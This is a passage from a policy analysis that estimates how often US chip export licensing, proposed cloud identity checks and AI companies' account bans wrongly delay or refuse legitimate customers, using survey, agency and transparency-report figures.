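About 56 percent of respondents reported average review times above 180 days, a third reported 300 days or more, and 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit. These percentages are consistent with 15, nine and six companies out of 27. Companies that named China as a primary market had a median of 210 days, compared with 135 days for companies that did not, but there were only seven of those.

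Of the CSIS survey's respondents, 54 percent said they had lost business because of licensing delays. Even if CSIS had drawn them at random, a sample this small would leave a range of roughly 35 to 71 percent. Several firms said they had stopped pursuing certain sales because they couldn't predict how long a license would take. Those sales never become applications, so licensing statistics don't include them. Several others had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood.

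The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran a shorter survey in July 2026. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports that 66 percent of companies had been waiting at least three months for licenses, and 31 percent had been waiting one to two years. Most said comparable licenses took one to three months before this administration. As effects of the delay, 73 percent cited sales lost to Chinese competitors and 55 percent cited sales lost to other foreign competitors. Those two percentages match eight and six companies out of 11 (or 16 and 12 out of 22), so the number of respondents may have been very small.

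Both surveys probably overstate the typical delay. Companies with a stuck application have more reason to answer, and the members of all these associations would gain from faster licensing. CSIS acknowledges this about its own sample and adds that it could not verify the answers. The surveys also cannot distinguish lost sales to legitimate customers from sales the controls were meant to block, such as those to a front for a weapons laboratory.

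Zheng also argues that most of the pending licenses do nothing for security because the buyers can get similar goods elsewhere. In the Council's survey, 82 percent of companies said that their pending licenses covered items with comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. If they are right, approving a bad buyer does little harm, because that buyer could easily go to another supplier. But the sellers judged what was comparable, and their goods ranged across technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare. The argument is likely to be weaker for the most advanced AI chips than for an industrial pump.

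### Why the averages disagree

One reason is that the official average leaves out pending applications. BIS describes the 62 days as the average for the applications it processed in 2025. An application it has held for a year without a decision doesn't count toward that figure, but will raise the average if BIS eventually decides it. An agency could therefore lower its average by delaying decisions on its hardest cases.

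Warren asked BIS for the number of applications received as well as the number processed, which would help to show how many are waiting. In the meantime, TTNews reports, citing unnamed people, that processed licenses fell by roughly 25 percent in 2025 and applications fell by 15 percent. If BIS kept up with its applications in 2024, it would have processed about 40,700 that year, then received about 34,600 in 2025 and processed 30,500 of them, adding about 4,100 to the backlog. If those had been waiting for 200 days on average, including them would raise the overall average from 62 days to 78.

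This rough calculation from secondhand numbers suggests that pending applications explain only part of the gap. The mix of goods could explain much of the rest. If 5 percent of the processed applications took 300 days each, the other 95 percent would have to average about 49 days to match the official figure. BIS could be fairly quick with most exporters and extremely slow with a few chip companies, and a survey of chip companies would find the slow cases.

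The BIS average gives each application equal weight, while the CSIS average gives each company equal weight, so in the CSIS average a company with three stuck applications counts as much as one with 300 routine approvals. CSIS also surveyed companies in early 2026, after the period that the BIS average covers.

Delays also affect exports to US allies. TTNews cites data from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The person familiar with BIS's operations objected that chips for allies need a license only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, these were unusually sensitive cases, and a 76-day wait is less surprising.

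So the official average and the surveys can both be accurate. For chip exporters, the surveys are probably the better guide to how long a license takes, though even they combine AI chips with older chips and chipmaking equipment.

### When a refusal or a delay is a mistake

Long waits and refusals aren't necessarily errors. A refusal was a false positive only if the buyer would have used the goods legitimately, which the license record doesn't show. Every applicant waits, so counting any delay to an honest exporter as an error would make the false-positive rate 100 percent. It makes more sense to count only the days beyond what a competent review needs, but nobody has established how many days that is. Exporters point to the 38-day figure from 2023, while the administration thinks reviews were too lax then.

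The main evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives for this view concerns the Entity List. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licenses for companies on the list, most of them for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, a practice it calls "rubber-stamping." It says it granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025, for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. Over four years, 2,100 licenses is about 130 a quarter, so the rate fell by a factor of about 25.

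The fall in licenses shows that policy changed. It doesn't show how many of the 2,100 licenses were mistakes, because BIS doesn't disclose what goods they covered or whether any reached people who shouldn't have them. Nor does it show how much of the fall came from denials, pending applications, or exporters who stopped applying. The government already suspected the companies on the Entity List, so stricter treatment of Huawei is weak evidence of whether BIS treats an unknown data center in Kuala Lumpur fairly.

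Inspections could help, because officials check in person. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. But 1,786 of them took place after shipment, so they could reveal only buyers whom BIS should have refused or watched more closely. The other 54, about one for every 560 applications processed, were pre-license checks, which can clear an honest buyer before BIS decides. BIS doesn't publish how many buyers passed either kind of check, or how it chose which buyers to check. If it chose the most suspicious, as seems sensible, the failure rate would overstate the share of risky buyers overall.

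Criminal cases give firmer evidence about a few buyers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, the red flags about new companies in the region describe a real and very large problem. But the case can't be used to estimate how common such buyers are, because one scheme can involve billions of dollars and only a handful of companies. It is also weak evidence of how well licensing officers screen buyers. Advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia did not need a license under these controls before November 2026, so smugglers who used those countries may never have faced an officer.

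BIS can also be too strict with some buyers and too lenient with others. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) report in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that the department has drawn criticism for allowing some Chinese firms to handle Nvidia chips, even though intelligence agencies and cabinet members saw a national security risk. Warren complains in her letter that routine applications wait indefinitely and that BIS has reportedly declined to blacklist more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. If both complaints are accurate, BIS is spending the extra time on the wrong cases, and the delays aren't simply a result of catching more smugglers.

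### The January 2026 rule for China

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. On January 15, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

The performance limit uses *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip must score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must then show, among other things, that:

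- US customers will not wait longer for their own chips as a result
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay within 50 percent of the amount shipped to US customers
- the receiving company will screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access
- an independent US laboratory will test the chips before they leave the country

The application must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are based there.

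Several of these conditions have nothing to do with whether the buyer is dangerous. A children's hospital in Chengdu could be refused H200s because Nvidia had already reached the 50 percent cap. The cap exists to protect American supply, so the refusal would not mean BIS had misjudged the hospital. Analysts measuring errors in misuse screening should count such refusals separately, but outsiders can't because BIS doesn't publish its reasons for refusals.

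The rule can treat a parent company and its subsidiary differently. A buyer in Shanghai can now get a case-by-case review of chips shipped from the United States, but its subsidiary in Penang still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips because the new policy applies only to users located in China or Macau. The presumption also still applies to chips that are already abroad. It's hard to see why the hospital-software maker in Penang would be a greater risk than its parent, though BIS may find it easier to enforce conditions on direct shipments.

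BIS expected the change to bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. This is a rare official acknowledgment that a strict policy keeps people from applying. In the same passage, BIS estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which seems far too low for a filing that needs supply data, a customer-screening plan and a list of remote users.

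### Whom the November 2026 rule exposes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already issued a broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and added controls on the weights of some advanced AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Because BIS never enforced the rule, there is no record of whom it would have wrongly blocked.

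The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is narrower, but it reaches two large groups that previously had little to do with licensing officers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip controls. (The same press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.)

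The first group is chip buyers without a US headquarters or parent in countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Until now, the main risk for a legitimate data center in Kuala Lumpur was that a cautious seller would refuse its order. Now a licensing officer can also refuse or delay it. The abandoned Diffusion Rule restricted small buyers less in one respect. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for up to 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the exception covered roughly 1,700 of them. The main exclusion in the November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of how much it buys.

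The number of honest buyers affected will depend on the number of applications, which nobody knows yet. For every 1,000 new applications from legitimate buyers, an average wait of 62 days would mean 62,000 days of delay, and a wait of 180 days would mean 180,000. If BIS failed to approve 15 percent of them, as it did across all goods in fiscal 2023, it would wrongly refuse or return 150. The rate for these buyers could easily be lower, because the 15 percent included applications that deserved to fail. It could also be higher, because BIS chose these five countries for their risk of diversion.

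The second group is data centers anywhere in the world that rent computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies such customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H200s.

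Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate that can also combine computing power across linked data centers. If it also counts customers together, 40 harmless Chinese firms with 20 H200s each would be enough to cross it. A data center near the limit could apply for a license, but dropping a few customers would be quicker. Like buyers turned away by cautious chip sellers, those customers would never appear in BIS's records.

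The rule also requires a license if a data center that bought its chips properly, with no Chinese customers, later supplies Chinese customers above the threshold. Commercial recommender systems are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security thinks they don't pose the same threat. A Chinese shopping app can therefore rent computing power to recommend products without counting toward the limit, but a Chinese company renting it to search for a malaria drug does count.

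The antiviral firm near Kuala Lumpur falls just outside this second control because its headquarters is in Malaysia and its Shenzhen investor, which holds 30 percent, is not a parent company. But its provider still has to check who owns it, so the firm will probably have to explain the investor, and a cautious provider might turn the firm away before hearing the explanation.

The most immediate risk is to data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold. To continue, they must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days of the rule taking effect (by February 17, 2027), or face future export restrictions. A data center that applied on the first day would meet the deadline if BIS took its official average of 62 days. If BIS took as long as most of CSIS's respondents reported, even a legitimate data center that applied on the first day would miss the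 deadline by three months.

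## Identity checks by cloud providers: official estimates and evidence from other sectors

No cloud provider appears to publish how often its identity checks turn away legitimate customers. The closest official data is a 2024 US estimate of what the paperwork for such checks would cost providers. Any error rate has to come from another field, such as selfie checks, bank screening or the US system for confirming that new employees may work. The missing data has mattered more since November 2026 because the new chip rule requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers.

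### Four places to fail

In a full KYC check, the provider collects identity and ownership details, verifies them, screens the names against government lists, and then watches how the customer uses the account. An honest customer can fail at any of these steps.

Under the 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foreign company would have to name its beneficial owners (people who control it or own at least 25 percent) and list the locations from which it will use the service. The antiviral firm near Kuala Lumpur could be unable to complete this check if its investor in Shenzhen refused to cooperate. Customers that passed would still have to report new owners later. If another investor's stake rose from 24 to 25 percent, the provider would have to verify that investor too.

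The proposal would let providers verify customers through documents, other methods such as database lookups, or both, as long as the provider forms a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. A legitimate customer's passport may have expired, or may spell a name differently from the company registry. A firm that opened last year may be missing from commercial databases. If the first check left doubts about a company, the provider would have to ask for more information about the people behind it, so honest firms with few records would face the longest checks.

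List screening produces errors of another kind, because the customer's documents can be perfect and the name can still match someone else's.

Monitoring continues after the account opens. The rule text in AGORA would have providers record the IP address and time of each login to confirm that the same person still controls the account. Because the provider has to judge from outside signs, a chemist who logs in through a private network from a conference in Seoul can look like a thief with a stolen password. Similarly, a sudden jump in computing use could come from a hijacked account or from a drug firm starting a large simulation.

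Customers who failed a step wouldn't always lose their accounts, because the proposal would let a provider restrict or closely monitor them during another attempt. It also calls for redress procedures but doesn't specify them, so a provider could comply with a staffed appeals desk or, possibly, an email address with slow replies.

### Why common names produce so many false matches

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider screens 1,000,000 people (customers and owners) against a list of 10,000 names. Twenty of the names are common, each belonging to 1 in 2,000 of the people screened. The other 9,980 are rare, each belonging to 1 in 5,000,000 people.

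Each common name matches about 500 innocent people, so the twenty common names produce about 10,000 false matches. Each rare name matches 0.2 people on average, which adds about 2,000. The total is roughly 12,000 false matches, or 1.2 percent of everyone screened. The twenty common names make up 0.2 percent of the list but produce 83 percent of the false matches.

If ten people on the list are customers and use their own names, the false discovery proportion is 99.9 percent. This is the base-rate problem again, but name screening is unusual in concentrating the errors on the same people. The average false-positive rate is 1.2 percent, but it is 100 percent for an innocent person who shares a listed name, at every provider that uses the list. People from countries where many share a few surnames will be wrongly flagged far more often.

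Arabic, Chinese and Russian names can each have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so screening software usually accepts near matches, which flags more innocent people. If this triples the number flagged, the provider has 36,000 alerts to clear.

Comparing dates of birth can greatly reduce false matches. If the birth years of the people screened were spread evenly over 50 years, requiring the same birth year would cut the original 12,000 false matches to 240. US banks have to collect a date of birth from individual customers. The minimum list in the 2024 cloud proposal includes payment details and IP addresses but not a date of birth. A provider that checks passports would see the date, but one that relies on database lookups might not have it.

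An alert doesn't necessarily block a customer, because an employee can review it and clear it. At 20 minutes each, 12,000 alerts would take 4,000 hours to review, or about a year's work for two full-time employees. If those employees wrongly refused even 2 percent of the innocent people, 240 of them would lose access. The check would still miss a listed hacker who signed up under a stolen name.

### What the official estimate counts

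The 2024 proposal would require each US provider of *infrastructure as a service* (rented servers, storage and networks) to run a written *customer identification program* that sets out how it collects, verifies and stores identity data. The proposal's legal basis was two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to conceal themselves by using rented US servers. President Biden issued the second in October 2023, adding a requirement for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

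To estimate the cost, the Department of Commerce (2024) made two sets of assumptions that are very far apart.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Providers affected | 25 | 1,837 |
| Providers that would need to build a program | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check per provider per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Yearly cost of checking those accounts | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Yearly cost of updating the written programs | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
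| Total yearly cost, including other items | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

The high total is more than 600 times the low one, though both use the same cost of $39 per new account, for about 20 minutes of an operations manager's time. In both cases, the Department expected providers to spend more on revising their written programs than on checking customers.

The low estimate is hard to believe because it implies that the whole US industry opens only about 2,000 foreign accounts a year. Allison and Triolo put the world market at roughly $180 billion when the proposal came out, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding about two-thirds of it. A company like Amazon surely gains more than 100 foreign customers in a year. The high estimate counts too many firms, since it includes 1,812 telecommunications resellers, and the Department acknowledges that most of them probably don't resell cloud services.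 Even so, its implied total of 1.8 million new accounts may be closer to the truth than 2,000.

All seven items in the estimate are work for providers:

- learning about the rule
- writing a program
- running it
- updating it
- certifying it every year
- educating foreign resellers
- processing reports about resellers and foreign customers

The Department's estimate does not include customers' own time. If each of the 1.8 million customers in the high case spent two hours finding documents, at $50 an hour, that time would cost about $184 million, more than the Department's entire estimate.

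The official estimate also leaves out refused and deterred customers. If the checks drove away 1 percent of the accounts in the high case, or about 18,400, and each loss cost the customer and the provider a combined $9,350, the total would equal the full $171.7 million. The 1 percent is a guess, and many of those customers would find another provider and lose much less. But the official estimate doesn't rule out a loss of that size, because the Department didn't try to estimate it. Some of the 21 comments it received on an earlier notice in 2021 had warned that the threat of account bans for whole countries would send foreign customers to non-US companies.

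The Department didn't put a dollar value on the benefits either, saying it lacked the data. So the estimate can't show whether the proposal is worthwhile, even if the compliance figures are right.

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of that year, but none seems to have followed. President Trump later revoked the 2023 order, the main basis for the AI training reports. He had issued the 2021 order on verifying foreign customers himself.

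### The objections and the reply

The most detailed case against the proposal is *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. One of its objections is that a provider can't tell foreign customers from American ones without checking both, since a foreign hacker could otherwise claim to be American. The rule text partly supports this, because providers would have to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who says they are a US person. The identical drug firm in Boston would avoid most of the process, but only after showing that it and all its beneficial owners are American.

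ITIF also expects delays, because staff would have to examine identity papers and business registrations from around the world, in many languages, without meeting the customers. This is hard to reconcile with the Department's average of 20 minutes. A German company with a public registry entry might take five minutes to check, while the Kuala Lumpur firm, with a Malaysian registration and a Chinese shareholder, might take days. Even if the average is right, it could be a poor guide to how long checks take for the customers most likely to give up.

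The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) raises the same point about Americans and adds that stores of identity data would attract hackers. The Center, a consumer advocacy group, also predicts that the requirements would push "most Americans" to stop using domestic cloud services. It gives no evidence for this prediction, which seems very unlikely given how many people already send identity documents to banks and payment apps. The Center is right, though, that the official estimate leaves out the economic effects of people opting out.

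Microsoft, which would have to run the checks, asked the Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and limit what providers must collect (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). A narrower rule would save Microsoft money, but customers would also have fewer items to get wrong.

None of these objectors estimates how many legitimate customers would fail a check.

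The usual reply is that cloud companies already have much of this information. Allison and Triolo note that providers routinely collect names, addresses and other basic details, and that the harder new task would be learning how foreign customers train their models. Commenters told the Department, however, that providers have no uniform set of data, though they normally ask for an email address and a payment method. For its low estimate, the Department assumes that one in five core providers has already built a program.

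This reply answers the concern about the cost of collecting data well, but is much weaker on wrongful refusals, because asking for a name blocks almost nobody. Errors arise when someone checks the name against a passport, a company registry or a list, and having an address field in a sign-up form doesn't show that a provider can do those checks accurately.

ITIF's other main argument is that the check would be ineffective, because it expects the attackers the government most wants to find to use stolen identities, shell companies or verified accounts bought from someone else. If so, the check would have low sensitivity, and honest customers would bear its errors for very little protection. I don't think this justifies rejecting every check, since false identities cost attackers money and a record of who opened an account can help investigators afterward. But it is a good reason to want figures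 on how often the check misses attackers and how often it blocks honest customers before making it stricter.

### Bills on remote access

Congress has mostly treated the cloud as a gap in chip export controls, and its bills would affect identity checks indirectly. The main bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS license remote use of controlled items, such as advanced chips, and penalize violations, as it already can for physical exports.

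Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill, *S. 3519* (2025), which went to the Banking Committee in December 2025. As of July 30, 2026, it was still awaiting a Senate vote, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). The law firm gave it a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate.

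The bill leaves BIS to decide which countries, chips and customers it would cover, so its effect on legitimate customers depends almost entirely on regulations that BIS has not written. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly and recommends a broader definition. This would close routes for evasion but also subject more legitimate customers to whatever checks follow.

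Freshfields adds that the bill's knowledge standard starts at negligence. A provider could therefore be liable for remote access that it should have noticed, which gives it a reason to ask more questions and to refuse customers who answer them poorly.

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce. Two House members introduced it on June 26, 2026 (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). A report wouldn't itself block anyone, but customers would have little chance of correcting a mistaken report they never learned about.

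BIS issued its data-center rule in November without waiting for the Senate to act. The rule narrows the Bureau's earlier position that cloud access is not an export, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the rule doesn't overturn that position entirely.

### Selfie checks

Many companies already verify people online by comparing a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people in *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics*. One product rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. (Engineers in this field call a wrongly rejected person a false negative, because the system failed to recognize a true match. In the terms used here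 it is a false positive.)

That product was one of only two that treated all the demographic groups in the study alike. Another product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. An average failure rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for some customers, as it does for people with common names.

A provider may have to verify several people for one business customer. If each genuine owner had a 10.5 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, a company with three owners would have a 28 percent chance of at least one failure.

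Cloud providers' final refusal rates are probably lower than those rates. Someone who fails a selfie check can often try again in better light, and a company that wants to spend $100,000 on servers can usually get a salesperson to help with its documents. However, the study took place in the United States, and a cloud provider with foreign customers would have to check many more kinds of document, some of them in scripts that its software reads badly. The 10.5 percent figure is evidence that first-attempt failures can be common, but the rate after retries is unknown.

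### Employment checks

E-Verify, the federal system that compares new employees' details with government records, provides better evidence of what happens after someone fails the first check. A worker whose details don't match gets a *tentative nonconfirmation*, which they can contest. If they don't resolve the problem, the nonconfirmation becomes final and they usually lose the job.

*Employment Verification* (GAO, 2010) reports that of about 8.2 million new hires the system checked in fiscal 2009, 2.6 percent got a tentative nonconfirmation. About 0.3 percent of all hires contested it and turned out to be eligible, and the remaining 2.3 percent got a final nonconfirmation. GAO found that officials couldn't tell how many of these workers were ineligible and how many were eligible but hadn't contested, sometimes because their employers never told them they could.

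So E-Verify wrongly stopped between 0.3 and 2.6 percent of hires, at least temporarily. Westat, a research company that evaluated E-Verify for the government, narrowed the range in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012). It estimated that about 6 percent of final nonconfirmations in fiscal 2009 went to eligible workers, which is about 0.14 percent of all hires, or roughly 11,000 people. Adding the 0.3 percent who got the mistake corrected gives about 0.44 percent. About a third of the eligible workers whom the system stopped therefore never got it corrected.

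Name mismatches were a problem here too. GAO counted 22,512 tentative nonconfirmations that resulted from them, and about 76 percent of those went to US citizens. A recent marriage or a different order of surnames can cause a mismatch.

These figures are old, and E-Verify may have improved since. E-Verify can also look up almost every American worker in Social Security files, while no cloud provider has a comparable database of the world's companies and their owners. I therefore expect that a cloud check relying on database matches would fail more honest people at the first attempt than E-Verify did. The lesson about appeals carries over better to cloud providers. Even a free correction process guaranteed by law can fix most errors and still leave thousands of people wrongly rejected.

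The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 cloud proposal would have produced some of the same data. Its paperwork section describes yearly certifications that give the number of failed verifications and refused accounts. The draft regulation is vaguer and has providers attest that they tracked failed verifications and recorded how each one ended. If the bureau had collected and published those outcomes, outsiders could have counted the customers who failed at first and later proved who they were. That count would have set a minimum for wrongful rejections, as the 0.3 percent does for E-Verify.

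### Bank alerts and closed accounts

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud providers are modeled on those at banks. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024) describes the proposed identification program as similar in many respects to the one US financial institutions use to combat money laundering. Software vendors often say that 95 percent or more of banks' money-laundering alerts are false, but they are usually selling a product to reduce false alerts.

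The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). These institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If each report came from one alert, 96 percent of the alerts led to no report. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on only 4 percent of the reports.

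The Institute wants lighter rules, so it has a reason to publicize wasted effort. The 96 percent figure also can't be converted into a rate of wrongly blocked customers. Most alerts end when an employee closes the file, and the customer never notices. An alert that leads nowhere may also have involved a real criminal whom the bank failed to recognize. For cloud providers, the figure is mainly a rough guide to how much human review they would need if they copied the banks' approach.

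Cloud providers might also get worse alerts than banks do. ITIF points out that banks can see the content of a transaction, including who is paying whom, while cloud companies generally can't look inside a customer's workload. A cloud provider would therefore have much less information for deciding whether a burst of activity was suspicious.

The banks' experience with *de-risking* is more worrying. A bank de-risks when it drops a whole category of customers, such as money transfer shops, to avoid checking them individually. For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), GAO surveyed banks along the southwestern US border and estimated that about 80 percent had limited or refused accounts for customers considered at high risk of money laundering, because those customers drew extra attention from regulators. This is a share of banks, so it doesn't measure how many honest businesses lost an account or how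 quickly they found another.

The cost threshold from the account example helps explain this incentive. Suppose a small foreign customer earns a cloud provider $500 a year in profit, and serving a front company would cost the provider $1 million in penalties and legal fees. The provider does better by refusing anyone with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a front. If 1 in 1,000 small companies with Chinese investors is a front, the provider will refuse all of them, and 999 of every 1,000 companies refused will be honest. It could investigate each company to find the fronts, but if an investigation costs $2,000, it would use up four years of profit from that customer.

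How far the evidence from banking applies to cloud providers depends on the penalties they face. Banks have paid billions in fines for failures in their controls, and cloud companies have no comparable history. Large cloud customers are also profitable enough that providers have reason to investigate them rather than drop them. The risk of being dropped is greatest for customers like the twelve-person firm near Kuala Lumpur, which has an unusual owner and a modest bill. Its provider could drop it without suspecting it of anything, simply because checking it would cost more than the account earns.

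## Account bans and appeals at AI companies

Unlike cloud providers, the AI developer Anthropic publishes how many customers it turns away. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices (Anthropic, 2026). The reversals are a reasonable minimum for the number of wrongful bans, but the true number could be many times higher. Nobody outside the company can work out what share of honest users lost an account.

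### From a flagged message to a closed account

Enforcement usually begins with software. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from Claude models. (The Digital Services Act, or DSA, is the EU's law on how online services moderate content.) Several classifiers can monitor the same conversation for different kinds of harm. OpenAI also uses classifiers, along with reasoning models and blocklists, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

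The first penalty is often a warning. In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns the user that the account may be closed. OpenAI can close an account without these steps if the user uploads child sexual abuse material. It can also suspend an account temporarily, which it treats separately from permanent closure.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff review each flagged conversation that may involve violence in context, including the user's behavior over time, and can dismiss the flag. If they find a bannable offense, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A user can therefore lose both their work and personal accounts if staff misread one conversation.

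For businesses that use Claude through its API, Anthropic bases warnings on the level of violations across the customer's entire account. Suppose a tutoring app sends 1,000,000 harmless requests a day and a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them. The app would get 100 false flags a day, in addition to any flags from students who misuse it. Anthropic doesn't publish its warning threshold, but if it is a number of flags rather than a share of requests, large honest customers will reach it sooner than small ones.

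Anthropic can also put a whole organization on hold for unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing. Any member who logs in can then click a button to request a review.

To appeal a ban, a Claude user logs in to the banned account and fills out a form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team investigates. OpenAI emails banned users an appeal link and has a separate form for people who can't find the email. It asks them to explain why the closure was a mistake. Neither company commits to a deadline on its help pages, and Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. OpenAI also warns that misusing the complaints process, for example by submitting plainly unfounded notices, may lead to further action.

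### Bans for reasons other than misuse

Anthropic's stated reasons for a ban are repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and violations of its terms of service. OpenAI's list also includes suspected account theft and failure to complete an identity or age check. Some of these rules can apply to people who have never asked a chatbot for anything harmful.

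| Ground | Developer | A harmless user it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported location | Anthropic | A student who signs up while visiting family in Moscow |
| Chinese parent company | Anthropic | The hospital-software maker in Penang |
| Shared login or API key | OpenAI | Two volunteers at a charity who use one account |
| Suspected account theft | OpenAI | A traveler who logs in from an unfamiliar place |
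| Missed age check | OpenAI | An adult in Italy who overlooks the 60-day deadline |
| Repeated cruelty toward the model | Anthropic | A novelist testing a villain's dialogue |

The last rule is new and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, applies only in extreme cases where the cruelty has "no discernible purpose." The novelist should therefore be safe from a ban if reviewers can recognize fiction.

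The ownership rule has a national security rationale. Anthropic argues in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that China and similar governments can compel firms under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those firms operate. Under the rule, the antiviral firm near Kuala Lumpur might again have to explain its Shenzhen investor.

As with export licenses, the overturn rate leaves out most legitimate users who are banned under a correctly applied rule. If the Moscow student appeals, a reviewer who applies the location rule will uphold the ban, even though the student meant no harm.

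Companies enforcing location rules can also ban people the rules allow. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes people who said they lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport to Persona, an identity-checking service. One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic supports New Zealand, and its region policy doesn't mention citizenship. Software that treated a Russian passport as a sign of being in Russia would make this mistake for every Russian emigrant it checked.

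That is only one possible cause. The reports come from users' own posts, and Anthropic had not commented. It may already have suspected these users for other reasons and asked for a passport as the last step of an investigation. Some people with Chinese passports passed the same check even though Anthropic doesn't support China either, which is evidence against a simple ban by nationality.

Meduza also quotes a letter to a banned user in Georgia that cited "a large number of signals" and a staff review but didn't name the violation. A wrongly banned user who gets such a letter has to guess whether to send a rental contract or an explanation of odd prompts. If many guess wrong, reviewers will reject their appeals, and the overturn rate will understate how many bans were mistaken.

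### Four half-years of figures

The four rows below come, in order, from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of Anthropic's Transparency Hub. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
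| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both rose about eightfold between the last two periods, while the number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold. So an appeal filed in early 2026 was roughly three times as likely to succeed as one filed a few months earlier.

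This may have happened because Anthropic banned a larger share of honest users, or because its reviewers became more lenient. A single faulty detector could also have closed tens of thousands of accounts in a weekend, after which staff reinstated everyone who appealed. Half-yearly totals can't distinguish a brief malfunction from a lasting decline in accuracy.

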